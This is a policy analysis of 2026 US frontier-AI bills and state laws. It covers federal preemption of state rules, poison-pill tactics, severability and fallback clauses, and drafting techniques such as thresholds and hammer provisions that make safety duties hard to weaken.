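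In mid-June, 203 state legislators, almost as many of them Republicans as Democrats, asked Congress to remove preemption from the draft, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). House Democrats' commission on AI also criticised the draft, according to McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026), as did industry and labour groups, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Not all of these objections concerned preemption, since the 269-page draft also covered job forecasts, teacher training and the cooling of data centres.

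Bullock put the trade-off most clearly, calling the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed but "net-negative as written" because of its sweeping preemption. Bullock therefore preferred the draft to the status quo only without the preemption, and such preferences make a provision a poison pill.

The sponsors could answer that a draft without the ban would never become law. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House had been sceptical of putting any strict requirements on companies. Trump had just signed an order setting up federal reviews of new frontier models, but the reviews were voluntary. In June, at least, there was good reason to think the administration would want something in return for binding rules.

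### The FRONTIER Act's narrower ban

After seven weeks of comments, the sponsors introduced the frontier-AI part of the draft on July 23 as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, with a rewritten preemption clause. The bill's text, given in Rep. Trahan's office's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would bar states from adopting or enforcing any requirement that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas: disclosure of how a developer handles catastrophic risk, outside audits of that work, and reporting of safety incidents.

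The clause also stops states from enforcing laws, so it covers laws they had already passed, despite the word "new". The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law as the clause's targets.

Everything outside the three areas would stay with the states. California's training-data law would mostly survive, since it has little to do with catastrophic risk. State whistleblower protections would also survive on a literal reading, which matters because the new bill dropped the draft's federal ones. *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, a statement by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, criticised that omission. A state could perhaps even ban the release of unreasonably dangerous models, as SB 1047 proposed, because such a ban is not a rule about disclosure, audits or reporting.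 Companies would certainly contest that in court.

One exemption in the FRONTIER Act resembles the 2025 compromise. It lets states regulate the businesses and people who use AI, provided that "no substantive obligations are imposed on developers" concerning how they build, test or release models. Many companies both build a model and offer it to the public, so a state rule on chatbots could easily break this condition. The consequences would be much milder than under the 2025 moratorium, where a law that lost its exemption would have fallen under a general ban, because the FRONTIER Act would block such a law only if it also concerned one of the three areas.

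| Proposal | State laws it would override | What states would keep | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium in the budget bill, 2025 | AI regulation in general; in the final version, only in states that took the new broadband money | Listed laws, if they placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI | Ten years, later five |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 draft | Laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models | General laws, ordinary liability, rules on use and deployment | Three years |
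| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | "New substantive obligations" on developers about catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting | General laws, rules for users and deployers, protection of minors, the state's own purchasing | No end date |

The sponsors narrowed the ban but removed its three-year limit, so states would have lost fewer powers but lost them permanently.

In exchange for preemption, the safety side would have got a stronger law than any state has passed. Companies would have to report stolen model weights even if nobody had been hurt, which closes a gap in the California and New York definitions. Each day of a violation would count separately towards the $1 million maximum fine. The Secretary of Commerce, unlike any state regulator, could suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Defying the order would carry fines of up to $10 million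 a day, and prison if the defiance was wilful.

But the ban still did not match the rule exactly, in two ways:

- **Timing.** The preemption section has no start date, so it would apply as soon as the bill became law. Large developers would then have up to a year to publish their federal safety frameworks. During that year, California could not enforce its own duty to publish one.
- **Smaller developers.** The federal duties apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The ban on state incident reporting covers safety and security incidents involving any AI model. If thieves stole the weights of a model trained with 10^25 operations, no federal rule would require the developer to report it, and a state could not write one for AI developers. The Commerce Department could raise the federal threshold but not lower it, so this gap could only grow.

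Drafters could fix both problems in a few lines without giving up a national standard by starting the ban when the federal duties take effect and limiting it to the companies that have those duties.

The narrower clause won some support. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, backed the bill, according to an announcement on Capitol Releases. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Obernolte's office, Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called the bill imperfect but said Congress needed one that could "actually pass this Congress and get signed into law".

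Neither chamber has voted on HB9925. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported on September 17 that none of those bills had reached the House floor.

### Taking the ban out

Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported on September 10 that senators from both parties might introduce a Senate bill as early as the following week. On September 16, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups sent Senate leaders a letter (ARI, 2026) with their minimum demands: binding standards written by the government, compulsory independent audits, and a federal floor that states could exceed. They wrote that Congress "should not eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards".

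Public Knowledge also signed this letter, asking for a bill with no preemption, though it had been willing to back one with narrow preemption. Groups often ask for more than they would settle for, so narrow preemption would probably drive away fewer supporters than the letter suggests.

By early December the sponsors of the main bills had met this demand. In the Transformer newsletter article *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare three bills and find that none would override stronger state laws, which they call "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". Each bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

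| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Trahan (Democrat) | Senator Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| Central rule | Evaluations, with no binding federal safety standards | Government approval before a company releases an advanced model | Government safety standards, with evaluators working inside the companies |
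| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | The government |
| Overrides stronger state laws | No | No | No |

The SAFE AI Act would also hold developers liable when their models harm others through unintended actions, and let the regulator limit how fast a company's models gain new abilities. Hashim and colleagues think its biggest weakness is that most of its measures would not start for 18 months. Without preemption, state laws would stay in force during those months.

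The revised FRONTIER Act is a rough test of whether Republican support depended on preemption. Obernolte led the July version, which included preemption, but he is not formally a sponsor of the new one, although Trahan says they are still talking. His absence fits the argument that it did, but the timing could also explain it. Democrats won control of Congress in November and take over in January, so Trahan has less need of a Republican partner in the House, and Obernolte may be waiting to see what he can get.

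The administration's behaviour counts against the argument that it would accept safety audits only in exchange for preemption. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House task force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, and that the MONITOR Act would in effect write the administration's current approach into law. The White House is therefore already demanding audits without getting preemption in return, though it may still prefer informal demands, which it can drop at any time, to a law that binds it.

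### Bills written to be rejected

Sponsors do not always want their bill to pass. "The Politics of Blame", a 2001 article by the political scientists Tim Groseclose and Nolan McCarty, explains why. They added voters to the veto-bargaining model. These voters don't know exactly what the president wants and learn about it from the bills he vetoes. Congress may then try to make him look extreme by sending him a bill it knows he will veto. Groseclose and McCarty found that presidents' approval ratings tended to fall after vetoes, which is why the tactic can work.

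In the earlier example, the governor will sign any law up to 6, so a sponsor who wants a law offers 6. A sponsor who would rather have an issue for the next election offers 7, provided voters think 7 is reasonable, and campaigns against the veto.

Either party could include or omit preemption to write a bill the other side would reject. Republicans could join a weak safety rule to a permanent ban on state laws, then accuse Democrats of voting against AI safety. Democrats could send Trump a strict bill without preemption, then accuse him of protecting AI companies when he vetoed it. A poll by Transformer found that voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown, so there is an audience for the Democrats' accusation.

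Sponsors who want a bill to fail have no reason to soften it, so softening it is some evidence of sincerity. The moratorium's backers halved its length and added exemptions, and the FRONTIER Act's sponsors narrowed its ban, so both groups evidently wanted their proposals to pass. The December bills are harder to judge. Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress meets in January dies, so Schiff, Beyer and Trahan cannot have expected to enact theirs this year. They may be making opening offers to the next Congress or preparing for the 2028 election. The SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor and the MONITOR Act resembles current White House practice, which makes opening offers more likely. The changes the sponsors are willing to make in 2027 will be better evidence.

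### The nearest case to a poison pill

None of these cases meets all three conditions for a killer amendment. The budget bill meets the first, because it became law without the moratorium, but fails the second, because the Senate preferred the bill without it. The third is doubtful, because although Greene's threat could have cost the bill its majority in the House, a former Senate aide told Obsolete that she would have faced "unbelievable pressure" to give in. The defence bill also passed without a ban, and neither chamber voted on adding one.

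The Great American AI Act comes closest to a true poison pill. Some people who liked its safety rules opposed the draft because of its ban on state AI laws. The sponsors needed at least some of them, since a bill with strict duties on AI companies would not pass on Republican votes alone. The sponsors had included the ban to win support, not to wreck their own bill, and by July they had narrowed it to keep supporters they were losing.

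It is still unknown whether the first condition holds, that federal safety rules without preemption would have had a majority. Historians of the Powell Amendment needed a party whip count to answer the same question about the 1956 school bill. Congressional leaders could take such a count now, because all three December bills would not preempt stronger state laws.

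## Clauses that decide what survives when part of a law falls

Opponents who lose in the legislature can still sue. If a court finds one provision unconstitutional, it must decide whether the rest of the law stands without it. No court decided how much of Colorado's 2024 act would have survived xAI's free-speech claim, because legislators replaced the act first. Legislators can settle much of this question in advance by specifying in the law what survives, and opponents can try to get different wording adopted.

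### The presumption that the rest stands

When American courts strike down part of a statute, they normally keep the rest. *To Save and Not to Destroy*, a paper from the American Constitution Society, a progressive lawyers' group, describes a duty to save the valid parts unless the legislature would have preferred no law to what is left. Kameny's *Are inseverability clauses constitutional?* explains the usual test. The remaining provisions must be able to work alone, and the legislature must have been willing to enact them without the invalid one.

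The second part is the same hypothetical question that makes killer amendments hard to identify. Judges seldom have a whip count to help them answer it, and Kameny calls their answers guesswork.

The Supreme Court came within one vote of striking down the whole 2010 health reform this way in *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012). Seven justices agreed that Congress could not threaten to take away all of a state's existing Medicaid money if the state refused to extend the programme to more people. Five justices barred the threat and kept the rest of the law, so states could choose whether to expand Medicaid. The other four thought the requirement to buy insurance was also unconstitutional and would have struck down the whole act. They accepted that a rule making chain restaurants list calories could work alone, but saw no reason to think Congress would have passed it alone. They compared such provisions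 to ornaments on a Christmas tree, which serve no purpose once the tree has gone. Sponsors who attach an AI safety bill to a larger package face the same risk, because a court could strike down their provisions with the rest even if they could work alone.

The Court has since moved firmly towards saving as much of a law as it can. In *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020), a group of political consultants wanted to make automated political calls to mobile phones, which Congress had banned in 1991. In 2015 Congress had exempted calls collecting debts owed to or guaranteed by the government, and the consultants argued that this favoured one kind of speech over another. Six justices agreed, but seven voted to remove the exemption and keep the ban, so the consultants still could not make their calls. Justice Kavanaugh's lead opinion said the Court would not let litigants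 play a "game of gotcha" against Congress by using one flaw to destroy an otherwise valid statute.

New York's RAISE Act exempts accredited universities doing academic research. If a developer persuaded a court that this exemption was unconstitutional favouritism, the court might apply the same remedy and extend the duties to universities instead of releasing the developer.

Legal scholars disagree about whether the presumption is too weak or too strong. Baude (2023) argues that courts should usually keep the rest of a law unless an inseverability clause, or something else with the force of law, requires otherwise. Legislators' hopes don't have that force. Campbell, in *Severability of Statutes*, argues that courts should strike down the whole act every time and let legislators start again, because severing creates systems nobody voted for. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), for example, the Court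 struck down limits on campaign spending but kept the limits on contributions, although Congress had passed the two together. But under Campbell's rule, anyone who got one unconstitutional clause into an AI bill could later cause the whole law to be struck down.

### What a severability clause adds

A severability clause tells the court to keep the rest. All three state frontier-AI laws have one:

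- **California.** SB 53, in the text from the California Legislature, declares that "the provisions of this act are severable". It also protects the law's other applications, so a duty that is invalid for one kind of company can still bind the others.
- **New York.** The amended RAISE Act, in the text from the New York State Senate (2026), confines a judgment to the part "directly involved in the controversy". It does not mention applications.
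- **Illinois.** The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538*, which is SB 315 as enacted, makes its provisions "severable under Section 1.31 of the Statute on Statutes". That section already covers Illinois laws in general, so the reference changes very little.

These clauses help less than their wording suggests, because courts would usually presume severability anyway and do not always follow the clause. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down the labour provisions of a federal coal law and, despite a severability clause, its price rules too. The American Constitution Society counts such rulings as an abuse of the doctrine by justices hostile to economic regulation. More recently, drafters have tried to remove courts' discretion. A California firearms law, the California Code's *Section 22949.70* (2022), makes "every provision, section, subdivision, sentence, clause, phrase, and word"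 severable, along with every application. Texas put similar wording in an abortion law, but in 2016 the Supreme Court refused to consider each application separately, calling a severability clause "an aid merely; not an inexorable command".

A severability clause is still worth having, partly because bills often contain statements that challengers can quote. The Affordable Care Act's findings called the insurance requirement "essential". After Congress cut the penalty for being uninsured to zero, a federal judge in Texas relied partly on those findings in 2018 to declare the whole act invalid. The Supreme Court threw the case out in 2021 because the challengers lacked standing. New York's AI law contains a similar finding, that "mandatory, standardized, and objective disclosures by frontier developers are necessary". A company that defeated the disclosure duties in court could quote it to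 argue that the rest of the law should fall too, and the severability clause would be the state's best reply.

### Inseverability clauses as poison pills

An inseverability clause, by contrast, provides that if one part of a law falls, other parts fall with it. Kameny accepts that legislators have good reasons to use one, such as fear that a court will leave behind an unworkable law or one they would never have passed. Such a clause can also preserve a bargain after the legislators who made it have left office.

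California's Proposition 22, which companies such as Uber sponsored and voters approved in 2020, let those companies treat their drivers as independent contractors. In return, drivers got guaranteed minimum earnings for time spent on trips and help with health insurance. California's *Business and Professions Code section 7467* (2020) makes most of the measure severable, but if any part of section 7451, the contractor rule, is invalid, the whole measure falls. The companies would therefore keep the contractor rule if a court struck down a benefit, but drivers would lose their benefits if the court struck down the contractor rule.

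In 2021 a trial judge found the contractor rule unconstitutional and, applying the clause, held the whole measure unenforceable. The measure stayed in force during the appeals, and the California Supreme Court upheld the rule in 2024. Drafters who use such a clause should specify that only a final judgment triggers it, because otherwise one trial judge's mistake could block a law for years.

Opponents of a bill can also use an inseverability clause to make the whole law easier to strike down. In 2001, when the McCain-Feingold campaign finance bill looked likely to pass, its opponents tried to add such a clause. They gave plausible policy reasons, but Kameny notes that the same legislators had until recently opposed any campaign finance bill. The Senate voted the clause down. In 2003 the Supreme Court upheld most of the law but struck down a few provisions, including a ban on political donations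 by people under 18. If the clause had passed, the ruling on minors' donations alone would have brought down the entire law.

Kameny describes legislators sabotaging a bill by adding an inseverability clause together with a plainly unconstitutional provision, such as a ban on flag burning. They can then vote for a popular bill, take credit for it and expect a court to strike down the whole law. An AI bill would be an easy target, because a rule against models producing "harmful" political opinions would sound protective to many voters and would almost certainly violate the First Amendment. If the same opponent proposes both the clause and the unconstitutional provision, the bill's sponsor should treat them as a wrecking attempt.

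Legislators have also used inseverability clauses to pressure judges. Pennsylvania's 1987 pay law raised judges' salaries and gave legislators a $12,000 expense allowance of doubtful legality. Under its inseverability clause, judges who struck down the allowance would lose their own raise. The court upheld the allowance, so it never had to apply the clause. Legislators used the same device in 2005, but Pennsylvania's Supreme Court struck down the expense money, refused to enforce the clause and let the judges keep their raise. The refusal is an awkward precedent because it protected the judges' pay as well as judicial independence. Still, it shows that an inseverability clause is no more certain to bind a court than a severability clause.

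### Fallback rules

A fallback clause sets out a second rule that takes effect if a court strikes down the first. In *Coercing the Judiciary, Hypothetically and Kansas-Style*, Michael Dorf (2015) separates substitutive fallbacks, which preserve as much of a law as possible, from coercive ones, which threaten judges with a bad outcome if they rule against the legislature. He reports that the research for his 2007 article "Fallback Law" found a fair number of substitutive fallbacks and only one that was arguably coercive.

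Congress wrote a fallback rule into its 1985 deficit law. The law made automatic spending cuts based on a report by the Comptroller General, an official whom Congress could remove. Expecting a challenge, Congress added that if a court rejected this arrangement, the cuts would go to both chambers as a joint resolution. The Supreme Court rejected it in 1986, and the fallback took effect. The fallback was much weaker, because the cuts now needed a vote and the President's signature, but it meant the Court did not have to guess what Congress would have wanted.

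Kansas enacted a coercive clause in 2015, in a law that would have ended the state courts' funding if they struck down a change to how the judiciary was run. Dorf argues that legislators' power to cut the courts' budget directly doesn't justify doing it conditionally, just as threatening to do something lawful can be criminal blackmail. Dorf adds that a threat written into law is more credible than a politician's warning, and easier to vote for because it may never have to be carried out. Kansas's Supreme Court struck down the change anyway in December 2015, and legislators repealed the threat early the next year.

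### Savings clauses and outside triggers

A savings clause keeps a new law from displacing other laws. The duties in the California, New York and Illinois acts are all "cumulative with any other duties or obligations imposed under other law". Someone injured by an AI model can therefore still sue for negligence, and the developer cannot argue that publishing a safety framework was all the law required.

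Federal savings clauses can preserve less than their wording suggests. A 1966 car safety law said that meeting federal standards did not exempt a manufacturer from ordinary liability. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court nevertheless blocked a lawsuit over a missing airbag because the claim conflicted with a federal rule that deliberately gave manufacturers a choice of safety devices. Clauses preserving ordinary liability in federal AI bills might have the same limit.

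California's law also has clauses that make it give way to federal law and federal contracts. It "shall not apply to the extent that it is preempted by federal law", which the US Constitution would ensure anyway. A less noticed clause suspends the act where it "strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract" between a developer and a federal agency. If a defence contract forbade a company to tell outsiders about failures in a classified system, the company would not have to report such an incident to California, even though Congress had passed no law overriding the state's. The word "strictly" narrows the exception, but the companies and agencies that write the contracts can still create such a conflict through the terms they choose.

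The three laws also let federal rules stand in for state ones, on different terms.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the state have to recognise a suitable federal rule? | No, it may | No, it may | Yes |
| What the federal rule must contain | Incident reporting about as strict as the state's, or stricter | Same | Same, plus comparable independent audits |
| What a company satisfies by following it | The incident-reporting section | The duty to report incidents, if it also copies its reports to the state | The whole act |

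In all three states, a company that chooses the federal rule and then breaks it also breaks state law, so the state can act even if federal officials do nothing. Illinois gives up the most, but only for a federal rule that includes audits. These terms govern only what a state offers voluntarily, and Congress can still preempt the state laws without meeting them.

Other triggers decide whether part of a law ever takes effect. SB 53's section on CalCompute, the public computing cluster, becomes operative "only upon an appropriation", so legislators can keep it from starting by never funding it. Triggers can also depend on court decisions or on other states. Thirteen states had abortion bans ready to take effect if the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, as it did in 2022. Under the National Popular Vote compact, members will award their presidential electors to the winner of the national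 vote once states with a majority of electoral votes have joined. Colorado's sponsor, who did not want his state to regulate AI alone, could have tied the 2024 act to a second state passing a similar one. That might have reassured the governor, but it would also have let opponents stop Colorado's law by defeating similar bills in other states.

### One AI law under four clauses

Suppose section 1 of a state law requires every large developer to write and publish a safety framework, and section 2 requires an outside auditor to check each year that the developer follows the framework. A developer sues, and a court rules that section 1 compels speech in violation of the First Amendment.

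A 2022 California law required social media companies to report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech. X, Elon Musk's social media company, challenged it, and in 2024 a federal appeals court found that the reporting requirement probably violated the First Amendment. The court sent the case back for the trial judge to decide whether the rest of the law could survive. In a 2025 settlement, the state gave up the reports and kept other parts of the law, including the duty to post terms of service. A requirement to publish an AI safety framework is easier to defend, because courts allow states to require factual, uncontroversial disclosures from businesses, and a description of how a company secures its model weights is closer to that kind of disclosure than an opinion about hate speech is.

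| Clause in the law | Disclosure duty | Audit duty |
|---|---|---|
| None | Falls | Probably stands, if the auditor still has something to check |
| Severability clause | Falls | Same, with a clearer instruction to keep it |
| Inseverability clause | Falls | Falls |
| Fallback: file the framework privately with the state | The private filing replaces it | Stands |

If the law has no clause on what survives, the outcome depends on how much of section 1 the court removes. If it strikes only the word "publish", the developer must still write a framework, and the auditor can check it. If it strikes the entire section, the auditor has to check compliance with a document that no law requires, and companies that already have frameworks could withdraw them. Manheim (2016) would have courts consider different ways to repair a statute and choose the one the legislature would prefer, which here suggests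 striking only "publish".

A severability clause makes a court more likely to strike only the invalid part of a law, but it cannot ensure that the auditor still has something to audit. Putting the duty to write the framework and the duty to publish it in separate sections would do more. SB 53 combines them in a single sentence. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the version of SB 315 that the first chamber passed, handles this risk better. Its auditor checks compliance with a section that also covers risk summaries and false statements, so some of the audit's subject matter would survive a ruling against publication.

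If a law with an inseverability clause requires both publication and audits, a developer that gets the publication requirement struck down on free-speech grounds also ends the audits, even if nobody claimed they were unconstitutional. A company that disliked audits more than publication would then have a good reason to challenge the publication requirement.

The fallback saves the most, and it is plausible, since the June 2024 text of SB 1047 had developers send their protocols to the state instead of publishing them. But it could also help a developer challenge the law. In many free-speech cases the state has to show that a milder rule would not have served its purpose, and the developer's lawyers would point out that the legislature wrote a milder rule into the same law. Sponsors can reduce this risk by recording what publication achieves that private filing cannot, such as letting outside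 researchers find mistakes. They should also expect opponents to offer a weak fallback as a friendly amendment, and refuse one they could not accept as the main rule.

### Tying preemption to the duties it replaces

Severability matters most for a federal bargain that exchanges safety duties for a ban on state AI laws. Suppose Congress passes both, and a developer then persuades a court that the federal disclosure duty violates the First Amendment. Under the ordinary presumption of severability, the ban would stand. It can work without the duty, and a judge could easily believe that Congress would have enacted it alone, since some members tried to do so in 2025. The federal disclosure duty would be gone, and the states would have lost their own disclosure rules. A severability clause would make that result more likely.

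Safety advocates who accept preemption could therefore use a narrow inseverability clause, under which the ban on state laws in each area lapses if a final judgment strikes down the federal duty in that area. It would work like Proposition 22's clause, but to protect the public. It would also discourage lawsuits, since a company that defeated the federal rule would face state rules again. The clause would take away only the benefit companies had received in exchange for the duty, though their lawyers might object that it penalises them for defending their constitutional rights. State disclosure rules might also fail for the same free-speech reasons, but states could try narrower ones, which the ban would have prevented.

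## Drafting duties, thresholds and deadlines that resist weakening

Severability and fallback clauses protect a law from judges, who can strike out only what is unlawful. With enough votes, legislators can remove any provision, change a definition, move a date or add something the bill's supporters cannot accept. Drafters can guard against each of these changes, but doing so usually makes the law blunter or harder to correct.

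### Crossing out one part at a time

A drafter can test a bill by crossing out each part in turn and checking whether the others still work. Take a bill that creates a state AI office and has the five working parts of a frontier-AI law:

1. **Who is covered:** developers on a list that the office keeps.
2. **What they must do:** write and follow a safety plan that meets the office's standards.
3. **What they must disclose:** the plan and any breach of it.
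4. **Who checks:** the office, which compares each company's conduct with its published plan.
5. **What happens on breach:** the Attorney General can fine a developer that the office has referred.

An opponent can disable the law by deleting only part 4, which sets up the office that keeps the list of who is covered. Without that list the law applies to no one, even though the other four parts are unchanged.

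The drafter can remove most of these dependencies. Suppose a redraft covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations and lists the topics a plan must address. The office can add developers and standards, but the duties apply whether or not it does. Developers send the Attorney General test results for each new model and reports of any incident that meets the bill's own definition. An outside auditor checks compliance with every section and can see unpublished documents. The Attorney General can sue without a referral, and a separate section bars state agencies from buying from a developer in breach.

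| Part deleted | What else fails in the first draft | What else fails in the redraft |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Everything | Everything |
| What they must do | Disclosure, checks and fines, which all concern the plan | Publication of the plan; test results and incident reports continue |
| What they must disclose | Checks and fines, because the office works from published plans | Nothing, because the auditor can see private documents |
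| Who checks | Everything, because the office keeps the list | Nothing, though breaches are harder to find |
| What happens on breach | Nothing on paper, but developers can safely ignore the rest | The same, except that they still risk losing state contracts |

Legislators faced this problem when they removed SB 1047's Frontier Model Division and had to give its tasks to another agency. The Great American AI Act, the federal draft of June 2026, had the same weakness. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, it gave large developers a year to hire a licensed auditor. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, would have issued the licences. Bullock finds CAISI's $100 million a year in a different section. If Congress had struck that section or failed to provide the money, there might have been no licensed auditors to hire. A sentence letting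 any qualified auditor do the work until CAISI issued licences would have prevented this.

Illinois wrote its audit duty to work without an agency, so no state body has explicit power to make rules for the audits. The only guide is the law's phrase "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which Bullock thinks is too vague to guarantee useful audits. Companies also choose and pay their auditors, so Bullock expects auditors to compete by being undemanding. An agency with power to set minimum standards would probably get better audits, but opponents could abolish it or cut its budget. As a compromise, the redraft lets an agency improve duties that already apply without it.

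Drafting cannot stop opponents from deleting a bill's coverage clause. But deleting it would be too obvious to pass as an improvement, so they are more likely to change the definition of what the bill covers.

### Three kinds of threshold and how to escape them

A threshold can also stop working even if nobody amends it, because technology and companies change. Drafters have used training computation, training cost and developer revenue to decide which developers a frontier-AI law covers.

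If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour, a training run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs $139 million. SB 1047 covered models above both 10^26 operations and $100 million, so it would have covered a slightly larger run. If the rental price halved, the run would cost $69 million and the bill would no longer cover the same model. A developer could also get a low price from a parent company that owns the chips. SB 1047 addressed this by valuing the computation at average market prices.

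A computation threshold doesn't depend on prices, but better training methods weaken it. Ho and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. At that rate, developers could match a model that takes 4 × 10^26 operations today with one that takes 5 × 10^25 in two years. That is half of a 10^26 threshold, so the law would not apply to the new model.

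Revenue has little to do with how dangerous a model is, and companies can rearrange it. A developer that earns $450 million from a chatbot and $150 million from business customers is above the $500 million line in the state laws. If it transfers the chatbot to a separately controlled company that pays $200 million a year to use the model, its revenue falls to $350 million and it no longer owes the heavier duties. California counts the revenue of affiliates, but only those under common control. It also measures revenue over the previous calendar year, so a developer that grows from $300 million in 2026 to $3 billion in 2027 has the lighter duties until 2028.

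A revenue test can exempt companies from even the basic duties. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the June federal draft required more than $50 million in revenue before a company counted as a frontier developer. The state laws have no such minimum.

| Measure | A drafter's answer | What the answer costs |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | Let a named body add models that match covered ones in capability tests | Developers can't be sure in advance whether the law applies |
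| Cost | Make it an alternative to the computation test, at market prices | Some expensive but weak models come under the law |
| Revenue | Count what anyone earns by selling the model, or count spending on training as well | Regulators need other companies' accounts |

A law's coverage is harder to escape when its two tests are joined by "or" rather than "and", because a developer then has to avoid meeting both tests instead of just one. But a revenue test has to be combined with one of the others, because on its own it would cover every large company that has ever trained a small model.

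Thresholds also need updating. Both the June federal draft and SB 53 provide for yearly recommendations on whether the definitions need changing, with the federal ones starting by 2028, but legislators can ignore them. An agency with power to change the threshold can act faster, but a hostile administration could use the same power to exempt almost everyone. A drafter worried about weakening would therefore let the agency tighten the threshold and leave any loosening to the legislature. The FRONTIER Act did the opposite, letting the Commerce Department raise its threshold but not lower it.

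A threshold that can only be tightened can end up covering more developers than a small office can examine closely. Even a fixed number covers more developers each year as computation gets cheaper, as the EU's threshold has. A law could instead cover the ten developers that used the most computation in the previous year. That threshold would adjust automatically, but a company might not know it was covered until its competitors had reported.

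### Duties that start by themselves

A self-executing duty binds from a fixed date without any further rule, standard or appointment. Opponents can't stop it by slowing down an agency, so they have to win a vote to postpone it.

Congress tried this on a large scale in 1984, when it was unhappy with how slowly the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was regulating hazardous waste. Its amendments were so detailed that *The 1984 RCRA Amendments*, a law journal article, compared them to "a package of new regulations issued by an executive agency". One provision required landfills and similar sites that were operating while they waited for a permit to apply for it by November 8, 1985. By the same date, they had to certify that they were monitoring groundwater and could pay for cleaning up and for any harm they caused. Any site that did not do so lost the right to operate.

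GAO's *Hazardous Waste* (1987), a report by Congress's auditors, counted 1,538 sites. Only 543 certified, so the other 995 had to shut, without EPA first having to win a case against any of them. The 995 figure overstates the deadline's effect. The Los Angeles Times' *1,000 Dumps May Face Fines, Prosecution* reported that most were small sites on factory grounds, that many of them had closed before the deadline, and that EPA knew of no major manufacturing shutdowns.

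The duty worked least well where it again depended on officials. Closing a site properly meant removing or capping the waste under a plan that regulators had approved, and EPA's rules allowed about a year. In the three regions that GAO studied, only 2 of 458 sites had finished by September 1986, and EPA expected the work to continue into 1990. Officials said they were short of staff and put permits first because Congress had set a deadline for those. EPA also found 23 sites still operating illegally among 133 that GAO reviewed, although these were mostly sites it already suspected.

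An AI law could forbid a large developer to release a new frontier model after a fixed date unless it had published a safety framework and an auditor's report. The developer would then have to show that it had complied before releasing the model, so the state would not have to detect violations afterward.

Specifying in advance what a good framework contains is difficult. California's duty to publish one is self-executing, and Bullock reports that xAI meets it with a "barebones" document describing its safety practices in general terms. A legislature can set a fixed date for a simple duty, but it usually needs an agency to specify a technical one.

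### Hammer provisions

A deadline for an agency to write rules is a weak tool by itself. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* cites a study in which agencies met only 27% of their deadlines, although they finished rules about 100 days sooner on average when they had one. The R Street Institute's *Federal agencies missed half their congressional deadlines* (2015) reports that agencies met nearly 80% of deadlines set by courts, and that one of the strongest reasons they missed those set by Congress was that missing them had no consequences.

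A hammer provision sets a strict rule that takes effect automatically if the agency misses its deadline to write a better one. Without a hammer, delay leaves regulated companies with no rule to follow, so the provision gives companies that dislike the strict rule a reason to want the agency to finish on time.

The best-known example is in the 1984 waste amendments. Congress banned companies from putting hazardous waste in or on the ground unless they treated it to standards that EPA would set, or could show that the waste would not spread. EPA's *Land Disposal Restrictions for Second Third Scheduled Wastes* (1989) explains the timetable, which required EPA to deal with a third of the listed wastes by August 1988, two-thirds by June 1989 and the rest by May 8, 1990. If EPA missed either of the first two deadlines, a "soft hammer" limited which landfills could take the untreated waste and required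 its producer to look for treatment first. After May 8, 1990, any waste without a standard would be banned from land disposal completely.

EPA (1990) announced the last of the scheduled rules on May 8, 1990, the day of the deadline. It expected this rule alone to cost industry $350 million to $440 million a year.

In the same law, Congress gave EPA six months to set standards for each waste that it listed as hazardous after 1984, but no ban would follow if EPA was late. EPA missed those deadlines, according to its *Historical Information about the Hazardous Waste Land Disposal Restrictions (LDR) Program*. An environmental group sued, and EPA was still issuing the resulting rules in 1998. The comparison with the older wastes isn't perfect, because six months was very short and EPA was busy with those wastes. But the agency, the law and the task were the same, so the hammer probably explains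 much of the difference.

It did not guarantee good rules or immediate compliance. A court later found that the standards in the last rule had not dealt properly with some wastes, and EPA had to reconsider those standards. EPA could also give companies up to two more years where the country lacked the equipment to treat a waste.

The food labelling act of 1990 used a gentler hammer. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had 24 months to write rules for nutrition labels and health claims, and if it was late, its own proposed rules would become final. It missed the deadline, and the proposals became final on November 8, 1992. FDA's *Food Labeling Regulations Implementing the Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 1990* (1993) reports that the agency revoked those rules on January 6, 1993, without asking for comments first, and replaced them with the ones it had been finishing. It had considered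 more than 40,000 comments and did not want companies to print labels twice. It also postponed most of the labelling requirements to May 1994 to spare companies hardship.

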